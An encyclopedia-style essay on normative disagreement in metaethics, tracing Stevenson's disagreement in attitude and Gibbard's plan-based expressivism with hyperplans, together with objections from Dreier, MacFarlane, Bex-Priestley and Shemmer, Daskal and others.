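# Normative disagreement as conflict between contingency plans

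## Disagreement in attitude before 2003

Normative disagreement is disagreement about what someone ought to do, may do or has reason to do. Moral disputes are the best-known kind, but two friends who differ over whether a third should sell her car also disagree normatively. People can agree on every relevant fact and still disagree about what ought to be done, and it is hard to say what they are disagreeing about. This is an old puzzle in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what normative judgments are.

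In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), the American philosopher Allan Gibbard argued that to judge what a person ought to do is to plan what to do in that person's circumstances. On his account, two people disagree when they plan incompatible acts for the same circumstances. These contingency plans are settled answers about what to do in certain circumstances, including ones the planner will never face. Someone who never goes to sea, for example, can still have a settled view about when a captain should abandon ship. The proposal is a form of expressivism, the view that a normative judgment is at bottom an attitude like a desire or a plan, rather than a description of a fact. It descends from the work of C. L. Stevenson (1908–1979), who argued from 1937 onwards that ethical disagreement is a clash of attitudes. Many of the distinctive features of Gibbard's plans are meant to fix faults in Stevenson's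 account of attitudes.

### Same facts, opposite verdicts

In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms*, Stevenson (1937) imagines A and B arguing about whether a public dole, meaning state payments to the unemployed, would be good. A is sympathetic by nature and B is not. Even if they found out every consequence the dole would have, it seems quite possible that A would still call it good and B would still call it bad, because A is sympathetic and B is cold. In a second version, A is poor and unemployed, B is rich, and they disagree out of self-interest. Stevenson thought that no rational method could then settle the disagreement. A could still describe the sufferings of the poor with enough feeling that B came to see them differently, but this would be persuasion, since A would have no more evidence to offer.

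A philosopher who believes in normative facts can easily explain the disagreement between A and B. On this view, there is a fact about whether the dole is good, and A and B hold opposite beliefs about it, which cannot both be true. Two doctors who disagree about the cause of an illness disagree in the same way. But this explanation requires normative facts, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* traces the early opposition to them to two worries. A. J. Ayer, the British logical positivist, rejected properties that no observation could verify. Stevenson cared more about motivation. He wrote that goodness must have a kind of "magnetism", so that a person who recognises something as good thereby acquires a stronger tendency to act in its favour. Ordinary factual beliefs don't seem to have this effect, since one can learn that most voters approve of the dole and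 feel no pull towards it.

One way to build in the motivational pull is speaker relativism, which treats the judgment as a report about the speaker. Its simplest form is a definition that Stevenson attributes to Hobbes, on which "good" means "desired by me". This ties the judgment directly to motivation, but it removes the disagreement. If one speaker says "This is good" and another replies "No, it isn't", the first means "I desire this" and the second means "I don't", and both can be right. Defining "good" as "desired by my community" restores disagreement only between members of the same community.

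Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, discusses one of the more careful modern versions of speaker relativism, called "indexical relativism". An indexical is a word like "I" or "here", whose reference shifts with the person using it. Indexical relativism treats "wrong" as an indexical that refers to whatever property the speaker's own moral outlook attaches to it. Dreier imagines himself saying that withdrawing from Iraq is not wrong, while a committed utilitarian named Alastair says that it is. If the theory is right, Dreier has denied that the withdrawal has one property and Alastair has affirmed that it has another. Similarly, if Alastair says "I live in Colorado" and Dreier says "I do not live in Colorado", nobody would say that they disagree, even though the second sentence looks like the denial of the first.

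Dreier treats the moral disagreement as data, so any theory that implies there is no disagreement is false. Rejecting the data looks like a desperate move for a relativist, since it implies that nearly everyone who has ever argued about a war was talking past the other side. The better defence is that the speakers share a context. Two people in different places can disagree about whether something is "here" if their conversation has fixed a region that includes them both, and perhaps a moral discussion likewise fixes one standard for everyone in it. In *Relativism and Disagreement*, MacFarlane (2006) shows that this defence recovers little of what he calls "lost disagreement". His examples concern what is tasty, funny or likely. In one, two research groups that have never heard of each other investigate an epidemic, and one concludes that it probably came from birds while the other concludes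 that it probably did not. Anyone who reads both reports will see a disagreement, and so will the groups when they meet, though no conversation between them had fixed a common standard. The point also applies to ethics, because many of the people one disagrees with are strangers or dead.

Expressivists also tie normative judgments to motivation, but they deny that these judgments report the speaker's attitudes. A person who cries "ouch" expresses pain without stating that they are in pain, and on the expressivist view a person who says "the dole is good" likewise expresses an attitude without describing it. According to Dreier, the speaker must have the attitude for the remark to be sincere, but having it is not what would make the remark true. So the problem with "I live in Colorado" does not arise in the same form, because A and B are no longer stating two compatible facts about themselves.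 But because expressivists deny that normative judgments represent facts, they cannot use the realist's explanation that two judgments conflict because they cannot both be true. Many expressivists do let people call normative judgments true, in a thin sense in which calling a judgment true merely repeats it. Dreier replies that calling judgments true in this sense only records a disagreement that still needs explaining. Expressivists therefore have to find the conflict in the attitudes themselves.

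### What an account of disagreement has to get right

"Disagree" has two senses. People can be having a disagreement, which is an activity, or they can be in disagreement, which is a state. MacFarlane (2014), in the chapter *Disagreement* of *Assessment Sensitivity*, illustrates the state with the ancient Greeks and the ancient Indians, who were in disagreement about whether to burn or bury the dead before Herodotus and other travellers told either people about the other. The activity can also occur without the state, as when two people who hold the same view argue because they have misunderstood each other or because one is playing devil's advocate. MacFarlane takes the state to be more basic, since having a disagreement involves taking oneself to be in disagreement. Whether people are in disagreement depends on their views about the subject, such as funerals, not on what they think about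 each other.

The state of disagreement also requires more than a difference between two minds. If one person has a headache and another does not, their states of mind differ, but they do not disagree. The same is true of some attitudes that have content. *Normative Disagreement for Expressivists* (Bernard 2025) gives the example of supposition. One person can suppose for the sake of argument that murder is wrong while another supposes that it is not, without the two disagreeing. An expressivist therefore cannot explain disagreement just by saying that people's attitudes differ.

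Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2017), in *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, set three tests for any account of normative disagreement. "Unity" requires normative disagreement to belong to the same genus as disagreement about matters of fact, so whatever makes one a disagreement must be present in the other. "Match" requires the account to count as disagreements all and only the cases that people would call disagreements before they had any theory. "Persistence" requires the account to explain how normative disagreement can survive agreement on all the non-normative facts.

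Expressivists easily pass the test of persistence, because two people's wants can conflict however much their beliefs converge. Unity is harder for them. Truth naturally explains conflict between beliefs but not conflict between wants, so one can fairly ask why the word "disagreement" should cover both. Most of the counterexamples in the literature, however, concern match, and many of them come from two sorts of thought.

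The first sort has centred, or *de se*, content, which is the content of a thought about oneself as oneself. Suppose Andy thinks "I am eating a sandwich" and David thinks "I am not eating a sandwich". In MacFarlane's treatment, David rejects exactly what Andy accepts, and could not come to accept it without changing his mind. Yet both thoughts are accurate if Andy has a sandwich and David has none. Dreier compares contents of this kind to a map with a "You are here" arrow. With the arrow, a map that is right on one street corner can be wrong on the next. Intentions and plans also seem to have centred content, since what a person intends is usually *to do* something. Critics later used this to argue that one person's plans cannot conflict with another's.

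The second sort is the agent-relative judgment, a judgment about what someone should do that need not come with a wish that they do it. Such judgments are common in card games. In a hand of poker, I may see that my opponent ought to fold and yet want him to raise. Bernard uses this case to show that a judgment about what is best for a competitor can conflict with the judge's own desires. The combination is coherent, and good players often hold both attitudes. An account that treats "he ought to fold" as a wish that he fold will have trouble explaining this.

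### Stevenson's two conditions

Stevenson first presented the idea in a 1937 paper, with an example in which A proposes going to the cinema and B insists on the symphony. He called this "disagreement in interest" and later renamed it disagreement in attitude, where an attitude is any disposition to be for or against something. His restaurant example comes from a 1941 essay, reprinted in *Facts and Values* (Stevenson 1963), and reappears in his main book, *Ethics and Language* (1944). Two men plan to have dinner together, and one wants to eat at a restaurant that the other dislikes. They may have the same beliefs about the food, the prices and the service, but their preferences conflict. The argument will end when they want to go to the same place.

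Stevenson distinguished ordinary disagreement in belief, where the opposed beliefs cannot both be true, from disagreement in attitude, where the opposed attitudes cannot both be satisfied. Most later writers have kept this formulation. The parallel is the start of an answer to the demand for unity, since in both cases each state of mind has a condition for success, and the two conditions cannot both be met.

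Stevenson distinguished disagreement *in* attitude from disagreement *about* attitudes. If one man believes that most voters will favour a new tax and another believes that they will not, they disagree about attitudes, but this is a disagreement in belief. Their own attitudes to the tax need not be opposed, just as people can disagree about head colds without having one. He thought that earlier theories linking ethics to attitudes went wrong by treating ethical claims as information about what people approve of, which left room only for disagreements that a survey could settle.

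Real ethical arguments involve disagreement in both belief and attitude, and Stevenson uses a wage dispute to argue that attitude predominates. A union representative says that the workers ought to get more, and the company's representative says that they ought not. The two may also disagree about the cost of living and the company's profits. But if the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this true but irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change anybody's attitude to wages now. The clash of attitudes therefore determines which facts are worth disputing. It also determines when the dispute ends. The union will stop arguing if the company comes to favor higher wages, even if the company still rejects the union's figures on living costs. If the parties agree on every figure and the company still refuses, neither will think the matter settled. This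 describes wage bargaining well, but it is less clear whether all ethical argument resembles bargaining. Stevenson himself noted that people often argue about ethics with less fixed and less selfish attitudes, and are as ready to redirect their own attitudes as other people's.

The account so far requires only that the two attitudes cannot both be satisfied. Stevenson usually added a second condition. In his 1937 and 1941 papers, it is that neither party is content to leave the other's attitude as it is. He weakened this in *Ethics and Language*, where only one of the two needs a motive for changing or questioning the other's attitude. The account faces difficulties both with the second condition and without it.

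Bex-Priestley and Shemmer describe two badminton opponents who each want to win. They stipulate that each player wants this all things considered and has a plan for achieving it, because someone might reply that a mere wish is too weak to count. Only one can win, so the two attitudes cannot both be satisfied. If Stevenson's other condition is dropped, that is enough for the players to disagree, but nobody would say that they do. If anything, they agree, since both think that winning is the thing to aim at.

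MacFarlane distinguishes attitudes that cannot both be satisfied from another kind of clash, in which one person could not adopt the other's attitude without giving up some of her own. Alvin and Melvin both want to eat the only cupcake on the table. Either could adopt the other's desire without any change of mind, because it is the same desire, *to eat that cupcake*, but only one of them can satisfy it. Meg wants to eat only the frosting and Peg wants to eat only the cake. Neither could coherently want both things, but both can have exactly what they want. MacFarlane admits that these verdicts assume a centred content for desires. If Alvin's desire is instead *that Alvin eat the cupcake*, these cases no longer show one kind of clash without the other. MacFarlane is happy to call both kinds disagreement and to ask which of them is present in a given dispute. This is harder for an expressivist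 about ethics to accept, because if moral disagreement is only a clash of the first kind, it is mere rivalry, like that of the badminton players, who compete as Alvin and Melvin do for a prize they both value.

Restoring the second condition excludes the players, as it should, since neither wants to talk the other out of wanting to win. But it also excludes many real disagreements. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer point out that an atheist disagrees with a Catholic whether or not she wants to change the Catholic's mind. They also describe a woman who thinks she ought to smoke and an acquaintance who thinks the woman ought to quit but hopes, out of malice, that she never realizes it. The acquaintance has no motive for correcting the smoker, and the smoker may have none for correcting the acquaintance, but they plainly disagree. Bernard observes that the Greeks and the Indians fail the condition too,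 since people who have never heard of each other cannot be discontented with each other's attitudes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* defends Stevenson on this point. It suggests that he meant the motive condition only for the activity of disagreeing, his main interest, and took people to be in a state of disagreement whenever their attitudes were opposed. There is decent textual evidence for this. In *Ethics and Language*, Stevenson describes people who differ in attitude but are too timid, too aloof or too busy to make an issue of it, and then speaks of changing such people's "disagreement in attitude to agreement". Read this way, he never denied that the smoker and her acquaintance disagree. But the defence leaves joint satisfaction as the only test for the state, which implies that the badminton players are in disagreement too. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer's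 dilemma is therefore still an objection to the account of the state, even if it is unfair to Stevenson.

Agent-relative judgments raise a further problem, and the motive condition has no bearing on them. If my judgment that my poker opponent ought to fold is a favourable attitude to his folding, then I am both for it and against it, because I also want him to raise. A spectator who has bet on my opponent wants him to fold. The spectator's want and mine cannot both be satisfied, yet we agree completely about what my opponent ought to do. Stevenson did distinguish moral approval from mere liking, on the grounds that someone who morally approves of a thing feels secure when it prospers and indignant or shocked when it does not. The distinction does not help here, because "he ought to fold" expresses neither moral approval nor liking.

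### One house, many funerals

The restaurant case feels like a disagreement and the badminton case does not, though the preferences conflict in both. This is probably because the diners are going to eat together, so they share the question "Where shall we eat?", whereas the badminton players are not trying to decide together who will win. If the diners chose to eat separately, each could go where he liked and the conflict would disappear.

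Simon Blackburn, a British expressivist, gave an example of the first kind in *Ruling Passions* (1998). He is inclined to permit smoking in the house and his wife is inclined to forbid it. They disagree because "only one of these practical attitudes can be implemented". Bex-Priestley and Shemmer read this as Stevenson's view again, still open to the badminton objection. Bernard instead emphasizes that the house is *our* house. On this reading, ethical discussion directs lives that people lead jointly, and attitudes disagree when they need to be coordinated. Rules for two separate houses would not conflict. This seems the better reading, since it explains why Blackburn chose a household and answers the badminton objection without appealing to a wish to change the other's mind. But it also implies that people who share no household, even in a loose sense, have nothing to coordinate. The Greeks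 could burn their dead and the Indians bury theirs without interfering with each other, and Bernard asks what the two peoples would be disagreeing about on Blackburn's account.

If the Greeks wanted everyone to burn the dead, Indians included, then the two peoples' attitudes could not both be satisfied, and they would disagree in Stevenson's sense however far apart they were. But the Greeks need not have wanted this. A Greek might have thought that the Indians ought to burn their dead without caring whether they did. Explaining the example therefore requires an attitude that applies to other people's conduct without being a wish about it.

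Gibbard's first book on the subject, *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), proposed acceptance of norms as the central attitude. A norm is a rule that requires, forbids or permits something in given circumstances. On this theory, to call an act rational is to express acceptance of norms that permit it. To call an act morally wrong is to express acceptance of norms that make guilt fitting for the person who did it and resentment fitting for others. Gibbard distinguished accepting a norm from wanting something. Someone who accepts a norm tends to follow it and is ready to avow it in discussion. I can accept norms that require a player with bad cards to fold, and apply them to my opponent, while hoping that he will break them. The Greek can accept a norm that requires burning the dead and applies to the Indians too, whatever he hopes about their funerals. On this account, the conflict is between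 what two people's norms require of the same person in the same situation, and neither has to want anything from the other.

Two people can accept different norms without disagreeing, just as they can have different tastes, so an account of normative disagreement must explain why one person's acceptance of a norm challenges another's. Gibbard argued that human beings evolved a capacity to be moved by norms because reaching shared norms through discussion helped them to coordinate, and so a speaker who avows a norm also presses others to accept it. This explanation again relies partly on conversation, which the Greeks and the Indians never had. Thirteen years later Gibbard kept his expressivism but replaced norm acceptance with planning, and he returned to the question of what it is to disagree with someone whose conduct one has no wish to change.

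## Gibbard's account of 2003: disagreeing with a plan

*Thinking How to Live* starts with one person deciding what to do. Suppose she has to decide whether to flee a burning building. Gibbard introduces the phrase "the thing to do" and stipulates that anyone who concludes that fleeing is the thing to do has thereby decided to flee (the passage is quoted in *Modeling with Hyperplans*, Yalcin 2022). The phrase expresses the decision and attributes no special property to fleeing. Most of the book works out how a language with such a phrase would work, and Gibbard asks only late in the book whether our own word "ought" works the same way. His account of disagreement is therefore primarily about how planners could disagree with each other. It is a further hypothesis that ordinary normative disputes are disagreements of this kind.

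### From "I ought to" to "she ought to"

On this hypothesis, the judgment "I ought to leave now" is a plan for now. Gibbard means "ought" in a strong sense, close to "must". The everyday word is often weaker. A young man in occupied France can say that he ought to care for his mother and also ought to join the Resistance, and still not know what to do. *Weak and strong necessity modals* (Silk 2022) analyses the difference between weak words like "ought" and strong ones like "must". Gibbard replies that "ought" is ambiguous, and that his theory concerns the use that settles what to do.

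People often think that they ought to do something and then fail to do it, which seems to be a problem for the theory. Gibbard discusses someone who thinks he ought to defy a bully but gives in. He says that this person is of more than one mind, and that the part of him that gave in never accepted the plan to resist. T. M. Scanlon, an American moral philosopher, offered a harder case, in which a man is convinced that he must ring his doctor but doesn't ring because he dreads the diagnosis. In his *Reply to Commentators* (2022), Gibbard suggests that the man is probably thinking "I must call, but not quite yet". He adds that he has lately retreated to a weaker view, on which someone can believe that he must act now and still not act, but is inconsistent if he does so. This view is easier to believe, but it implies that the judgment is not simply the plan, since someone can make the judgment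 without having the plan.

Judgments about other people need another step. Gibbard imagines Sherlock Holmes thinking about what his landlady, Mrs Hudson, should do in a predicament while they are out of contact. Holmes can't decide for her, because she can't act on his thinking as he can later act on his own plans. But he can plan for the hypothetical case of being in her plight. In a 2006 reply to critics, Gibbard put the point more exactly, saying that to believe a person ought to do something is to require it of oneself for the case of being in precisely that person's situation. Such a plan differs from a prediction, since Holmes might expect that he would panic in her place, and from a wish about what Mrs Hudson will do.

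"Precisely" is meant strictly. As Dreier explains, if the other person is in an angry mood or is an only child, the circumstances include that too, and what else they must include was later disputed. Many of these plans are therefore for situations the planner will certainly never face. Ayars (2022), in *Deciding for Others*, reports a common doubt about whether anyone really makes such plans. People have views about what the president of Venezuela ought to do, or a character in a fantasy novel, and it is hard to see what our ancestors would have gained from preparing for those cases. Gibbard answers that such planning began as "rehearsal for life" and that people came to find it fascinating in itself. Ayars has some sympathy with the doubt but does not think it decisive, which seems right. People plainly do spend hours on what a fictional character should have done, so the doubt is only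 about whether to call this planning.

For moral judgments, Gibbard uses the word "plan" in a sense further from its usual meaning. In his Tanner Lectures at Berkeley, *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (2006), he still ties moral wrongness to guilt and resentment, but he now treats a judgment that a feeling is warranted as something like a plan to have it. Suppose you take a piece of cake I had hoped for, and I feel a flash of resentment. If I then reflect that you had as much right to it as I did, the resentment may subside. The judgment guides the feeling somewhat as a plan guides action, even though people don't choose feelings the way they choose a route to work. Two people who disagree about whether an act is wrong therefore have conflicting plans for how to feel about it.

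### Caesar on the Ides of March

Two people disagree in plan when they plan incompatible acts for the same circumstances. Gibbard's example is Caesar and Brutus on the Ides of March. Caesar wants to go to the Senate, where Brutus and the other conspirators are waiting to kill him. Brutus also wants Caesar to go. Caesar's going would satisfy both men, so by Stevenson's test they do not disagree in attitude about it. But they have different plans for what to do if in Caesar's position that morning. Caesar plans to go, while Brutus's plan for that position is to stay at home, because going means death. Nobody in Caesar's position could carry out both plans, and in this sense the two men disagree about whether Caesar ought to go.

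The example is clearer if Caesar has believed every warning and still thinks that a man in his position should not hide at home. He and Brutus then disagree only about what to do when assassins are waiting. In the familiar story, Caesar does not know about the daggers, so the two also disagree about a fact.

Stevenson's test wrongly counts the badminton players' rivalry as disagreement, but Gibbard's account does not. Call the players Ann and Beth. Ann plans to play for the win in the case of being Ann at match point. Beth hopes that Ann will miss, but she has the same plan for that case. The same is true with the names reversed. Only one can succeed, but their plans agree for every position on the court. They would disagree if Ann had injured her knee and Beth thought that, in Ann's place, the thing to do was to retire.

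Gibbard's account also handles other cases that troubled Stevenson's more easily. My judgment that my poker opponent ought to fold is a plan to fold if I am the one holding his cards, and I can have this plan while hoping that he raises. The spectator who has bet on him has the same plan but hopes that he folds. An ancient Greek can plan to burn the dead if he is an Indian mourner, without having met an Indian or caring what Indians do. The Greeks and the Indians can therefore disagree about what to do in an Indian mourner's situation.

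The same method distinguishes disagreements from differences in taste. Gibbard can't stand asparagus and his wife loves it. In the 2022 reply, he asks how to feel about eating it if he is his wife, with her tastes, and his answer is to love it, so they don't disagree. He then considers the case of being someone who delights in torturing people. He plans to abhor torture even in that case, so he disagrees with the torturer. These verdicts depend on Gibbard's own plans, but that fits his proposal, which is about what it is to regard something as a matter of taste. Someone with other plans would classify things differently. For example, Gibbard once knew an Australian who abhorred socks with sandals and did not seem to regard this as a matter of taste.

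### Nine hyperplans

The account so far covers simple judgments, but "ought" also occurs inside longer sentences. A person can say "If Caesar ought to go even when there is a plot, then he ought to go when there isn't one" without having decided what to do in either case. Explaining "Caesar ought to go" by the plan a speaker expresses with it is therefore not enough, because this speaker expresses no such plan. Dreier calls this the problem of embedding. The standard treatment of factual sentences assigns to each sentence the set of possible worlds where it is true and then combines the sets. Gibbard does the same with plans.

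Real plans have gaps, so Gibbard uses an idealised plan, called a hyperplan, that covers every circumstance in which anyone might have to choose. In each circumstance, it permits or forbids each available act and permits at least one. In symbols, if a(s) is the set of acts open to an agent in circumstance s, a hyperplan p selects a non-empty subset p(s) of a(s). As Yalcin stresses, a hyperplan settles what is okay for every planner, actual or possible, so it does not belong to any one person.

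A small model illustrates this with two circumstances, being Caesar when there is a plot and being Caesar when there is none, and two acts in each, going and staying. In each circumstance, a hyperplan can permit only going, only staying, or both. This gives 3 × 3 = 9 hyperplans, numbered here for reference.

| | No plot: permits only going | No plot: permits only staying | No plot: permits both |
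| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Plot: permits only going** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Plot: permits only staying** | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **Plot: permits both** | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The set of hyperplans a person has not ruled out represents her state of mind. The judgment that Caesar ought to go when there is a plot leaves hyperplans 1 to 3, and its denial leaves the other six. No hyperplan is in both sets, so anyone who accepted both would have ruled out every hyperplan. Brutus thinks that Caesar ought to stay when there is a plot, which leaves hyperplans 4 to 6. These do not overlap with Caesar's 1 to 3.

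In the Tanner Lectures, Gibbard explains why it matters that no hyperplan is left. As a first approximation, inconsistent plans are defective because nobody can carry them all out. If I plan to be both here and on top of Mount Kenya today, one plan will fail. But this can't be the whole explanation, because he also wants to count plans as inconsistent when nobody will ever be in a position to carry them out, such as plans for being Brutus on the Ides of March. Those plans are defective because no complete contingency plan for living can include them all.

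The model also handles the sentence with "if". The conditional about Caesar excludes only two of the nine hyperplans, 2 and 3, where he must go when there is a plot but need not go when there isn't one. Adding the premise that he ought to go when there is a plot leaves only hyperplan 1. Hyperplan 1 requires going when there is no plot, so the conclusion follows. Logicians test factual arguments the same way, counting an argument as valid if its conclusion holds in every case that the premises leave open.

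To include beliefs, Gibbard pairs each hyperplan with a way the world might be. With two possibilities, plot or no plot, there are eighteen pairs. "Caesar ought to go today" now keeps six of them: 1, 2 and 3 paired with a plot, and 1, 4 and 7 paired with no plot. Suppose two senators both accept hyperplan 4, on which Caesar must stay if there is a plot and go if there is none. They will still disagree about whether he ought to go today if only one of them believes there is a plot. Learning the facts would end their dispute, but not the one between Brutus and a well-informed Caesar. The model can therefore represent normative disagreement that persists when people agree on the facts.

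### Indifference is not indecision

Dreier argues that this apparatus has trouble with the word "not". His example is Judith, who has views on etiquette. Start with "Judith thinks you ought to write the invitation by hand" and negate it in different places:

- It is not the case that Judith thinks you ought to write it by hand. (She may have no view.)
- Judith thinks it is not the case that you ought to write it by hand. (She thinks printing is fine too.)
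- Judith thinks you ought not to write it by hand.

Planning seems to offer too few states of mind for all of these. Judith can plan to write by hand, plan not to, or have no plan, and none of these is the view that either way is fine. Dreier argues that a set of hyperplans, some with handwriting and some with printing, does not represent that view either, because it represents someone undecided, just as a set of worlds, some with an odd number of stars in our galaxy and some with an even number, represents someone agnostic about whether the number is odd or even. Judith resolves an indecision if she is undecided and then settles on handwriting, but she changes her mind if she used to think that printing was fine and now thinks it forbidden.

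Dreier's argument works if each hyperplan must choose exactly one act in each circumstance. Gibbard later called plans of this kind "strategies". If only strategies are allowed, the Caesar model has 2 × 2 = 4 plans instead of nine. "Caesar ought to go when there is a plot" keeps two of them, and its denial keeps the other two, the same two that "Caesar ought to stay" would keep. The model then cannot represent the view that he may do either. But on the definition in Gibbard's book, which Yalcin quotes and Ayars also uses, a hyperplan may permit several acts. Someone who thinks that Caesar may go or stay when there is a plot keeps hyperplans 7 to 9, and someone with no view keeps all nine. So Dreier is wrong to say that Gibbard's formal objects cannot represent the third status.

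This does not fully answer Dreier, who expected that somebody could supply richer formal objects. His question is what states of mind those objects stand for. Writing "permits both" in a table does not explain what it is for Judith to permit both.

Gibbard had offered an answer in the Tanner Lectures, where he divides thinking what to do into two stages. In the first, a person forms preferences, which he calls valences. In the second, if several acts tie for first place, she picks one, because she has to do something. Normative judgment belongs to the first stage. Believing that an act is okay means ruling out preferring any alternative to it. Believing that one ought to do it means believing that it is okay to do and not okay not to do. Dreier eventually suggests something similar, that Judith is indifferent between writing and printing. He points out that being indifferent between two brands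 of cola is not the same as being undecided between a soft drink and water on a hot day. This is a good answer, because indifference is a settled attitude that we can recognise without already having the concept of permission.

Yalcin was surprised to find preference in Gibbard's account, since planning was supposed to be a separate state of mind. He also argues that deciding to do something and judging that one ought to do it cannot be the same state, because a decision can be more specific than the judgment. I might decide to walk to the couch and to step off with my left foot without thinking that I *ought* to start with the left, since the right would do equally well. Gibbard accepts the distinction in his reply. He says that he meant "planning" to cover only choosing between acts on their merits, not picking one from a tie. He suggests that he should perhaps drop the word "plan" and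 talk instead about what people permit, forbid or require of themselves.

The definition of disagreement needs the same correction, because two people disagree only if one rules out something the other permits. If I plan to start with my left foot, and you plan to start with your right for the case of being me, we have planned incompatible acts for the same circumstances, in the everyday sense of "plan". But we don't disagree, because neither of us has ruled out starting with the other foot.

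The new wording can seem circular, because "permitting oneself an act" sounds like another name for believing it permissible. Gibbard agrees that they are the same state, but thinks he can identify it by its role in leading to action. A person permits herself some acts and forbids herself others, picks one of the permitted acts if there are several, and does it. This seems adequate for one's own choices, since what people forbid themselves shows up in what they do. It is less clearly adequate for Holmes's judgment about Mrs Hudson, which will never lead him to pick an act or perform one.

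### From one mind to two

The model explains what a single person can coherently accept. Ayars grants that it shows why one person would be inconsistent in judging both that Mary should leave her marriage and that it is not the case that she should. But if I make the first judgment and you make the second, neither of us is inconsistent. Gibbard's account depends on inferring that two people disagree from the fact that no one person could coherently hold both their plans. This inference fails for centred thoughts like Andy's "I am eating a sandwich" and David's "I am not", which can both be right, so Gibbard has to give a reason for treating plans differently.

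Gibbard argues that nobody can plan over time without placing some trust in earlier conclusions, since there is no time to think everything through again. Suppose on Monday I settle what to do on Friday. When Friday comes, I can accept Monday's conclusion or reject it. If I reject it, I have changed my mind, which is different from having had a headache on Monday and not having one now. The 2022 reply describes memory as communication from a past self to a later self. If that is right, accepting my own earlier conclusion is somewhat like accepting another person's. Holmes can't act for Mrs Hudson, but if they could talk, she could accept or reject his conclusion about her predicament much as she could one of her own from the day before.

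Gibbard argued in 2003 that people share their thoughts, and that planning together helps them manage "the chess of life". Chess players improve by going over positions with other people, including positions from games that neither of them played. Say a friend looks at the board and tells me to give up the bishop. I can learn from this only if I take it as an answer to a question I am also asking, about what to do in that position. If I took it as a report on my friend's state of mind, like the news that he has a headache, I would have nothing to accept or reject. People who want help with their plans therefore have reason to treat one another's plans as open to agreement and disagreement. This fits Gibbard's later picture of conversation, in which a speaker who voices a normative judgment proposes that her hearers come to share her state of mind. They are more likely to do so if they think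 she is sincere and in a position to know.

This practical argument gives planners a reason to *treat* a clash of plans as a disagreement, but it doesn't derive disagreement from anything more basic. Gibbard admits this. He leaves disagreement unexplained and uses it to explain negation, so that to accept the denial of a judgment is to disagree with the judgment. He answers the complaint that this is theft by saying that his opponents help themselves to an unexplained notion of truth, and "It's a thieving world". Yalcin finds this a touch glib, given how much work philosophers have done on what gives mental states their content. Dreier sees a more serious danger. If expressivists can say nothing more about disagreement, then for all they know the ordinary notion applies only to states of mind that represent facts, in which case they have no right to use it for plans.

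The argument also fits poorly with Gibbard's own example. Brutus and Caesar are not planning together on the Ides of March. Brutus keeps his view about what to do in Caesar's place to himself, and he certainly does not want Caesar to adopt it. Gibbard could say that the benefits of shared planning explain a general habit, and that the habit extends to enemies, just as we count a liar's secret beliefs as true or false though he will never discuss them. That is plausible for people who already have the habit, but it gives less reason to someone who expects to learn nothing from the other person's planning. If neither person expects to learn from the other, they are at an impasse.

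## 2009 to 2017: when two people plan for the same circumstances

On Gibbard's account, Caesar and Brutus disagree because they have incompatible plans for the same circumstances. If Brutus were planning for slightly different circumstances, such as those of a man just like Caesar but with Brutus's nerves, each plan could be right for its own case and they would not disagree. Whether two people disagree therefore depends on what counts as part of the circumstances. Between 2009 and 2017, several critics doubted that Gibbard could specify this correctly.

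### Being someone else

Daskal (2009), in *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, gives an example in which his own throat is dry. Jeremy plans to take a drink if in Daskal's shoes, and Alice plans not to. Their plans look incompatible, but they need not be if being in Daskal's shoes only means having a dry throat, a drink within reach and so on. Jeremy can then plan separately for himself and for Alice being in that situation, accepting both "if I, Jeremy, am in his shoes, drink" and "if Alice is in his shoes, don't drink". Alice can accept the same two plans, and then she and Jeremy agree about everything.

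Gibbard avoids this by counting the agent's identity as part of the circumstances. Being in Daskal's shoes means being Daskal in Daskal's situation. Jeremy and Alice are therefore planning for the same case, and their plans for it are incompatible. Daskal notes that such plans differ from ordinary contingency plans, such as my plan for what to do, as myself, if my car breaks down. According to Ayars, Gibbard accepts that someone could plan one thing for being Jane and another for being Mary, even if the two women's situations were otherwise exactly alike. Some philosophers would call this planner confused, because they take it to be a conceptual truth that what people ought to do can't differ unless something else differs too.

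Gibbard also argues that people can plan for being someone else, even though Jeremy could not have been Daskal however the world had gone. He does so in a later book, in a passage that Ridge (2018) quotes in *Expressivism and Collectives*. Gibbard is convinced that he is the genetic son of Harold Gibbard, and if he is, nobody with a different father could have been him. Yet he can't completely rule out that the man who raised him was not his genetic father, and he can decide which of the two men to honour if that turns out to be true. He can't quite rule out being Caesar either, so he can plan for that too.

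### The player who would rather lose

Even when two people plan for the same person's position, it can be unclear how much of that person's mind the position includes. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer show this with a second badminton match. Gibbard could explain why the players in the first match didn't disagree, since each planned to win from either side of the net. Now imagine that you play one of them, and that you are not competitive and would prefer her to win. She plans to win if she is on your side of the court, while you plan to lose there. By Gibbard's definition you disagree, but this seems no more a disagreement than the first match was.

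Gibbard can reply that your indifference is one of your circumstances. If your opponent plans for being on your side of the net with your attitude to the game, she will plan to lose too. But Bex-Priestley and Shemmer object that if the circumstances include all of the agent's mental states, it becomes unclear how anyone could plan differently from anyone else.

A fuller version of the dry-throat example shows how much depends on the description. On a fast day, a thirsty man has a glass of water in front of him. The water is contaminated, but he has every reason to think it is clean. He cares more about keeping the fast than about his thirst. Jeremy thinks fasting is pointless, while Alice thinks people ought to keep the fast whether or not they care about it.

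| What the plan takes as given | Jeremy's plan | Alice's plan | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outward situation only: dry throat, contaminated water, fast day | Don't drink | Don't drink | They agree |
| The same, plus his belief that the water is clean | Drink | Don't drink | They disagree |
| The same, plus his wish above all to keep the fast | Don't drink | Don't drink | They agree |

In the top row Jeremy refuses the water because it would make him ill. In the middle row he plans for someone who has no reason to suspect the water, so he drinks. In the bottom row he plans for someone who cares about the fast more than anything else that day, so he doesn't plan to break it, although he thinks fasting is pointless. Alice's plan never changes. Jeremy's and Alice's opinions and the facts about the thirsty man stay the same throughout, but the verdict changes twice.

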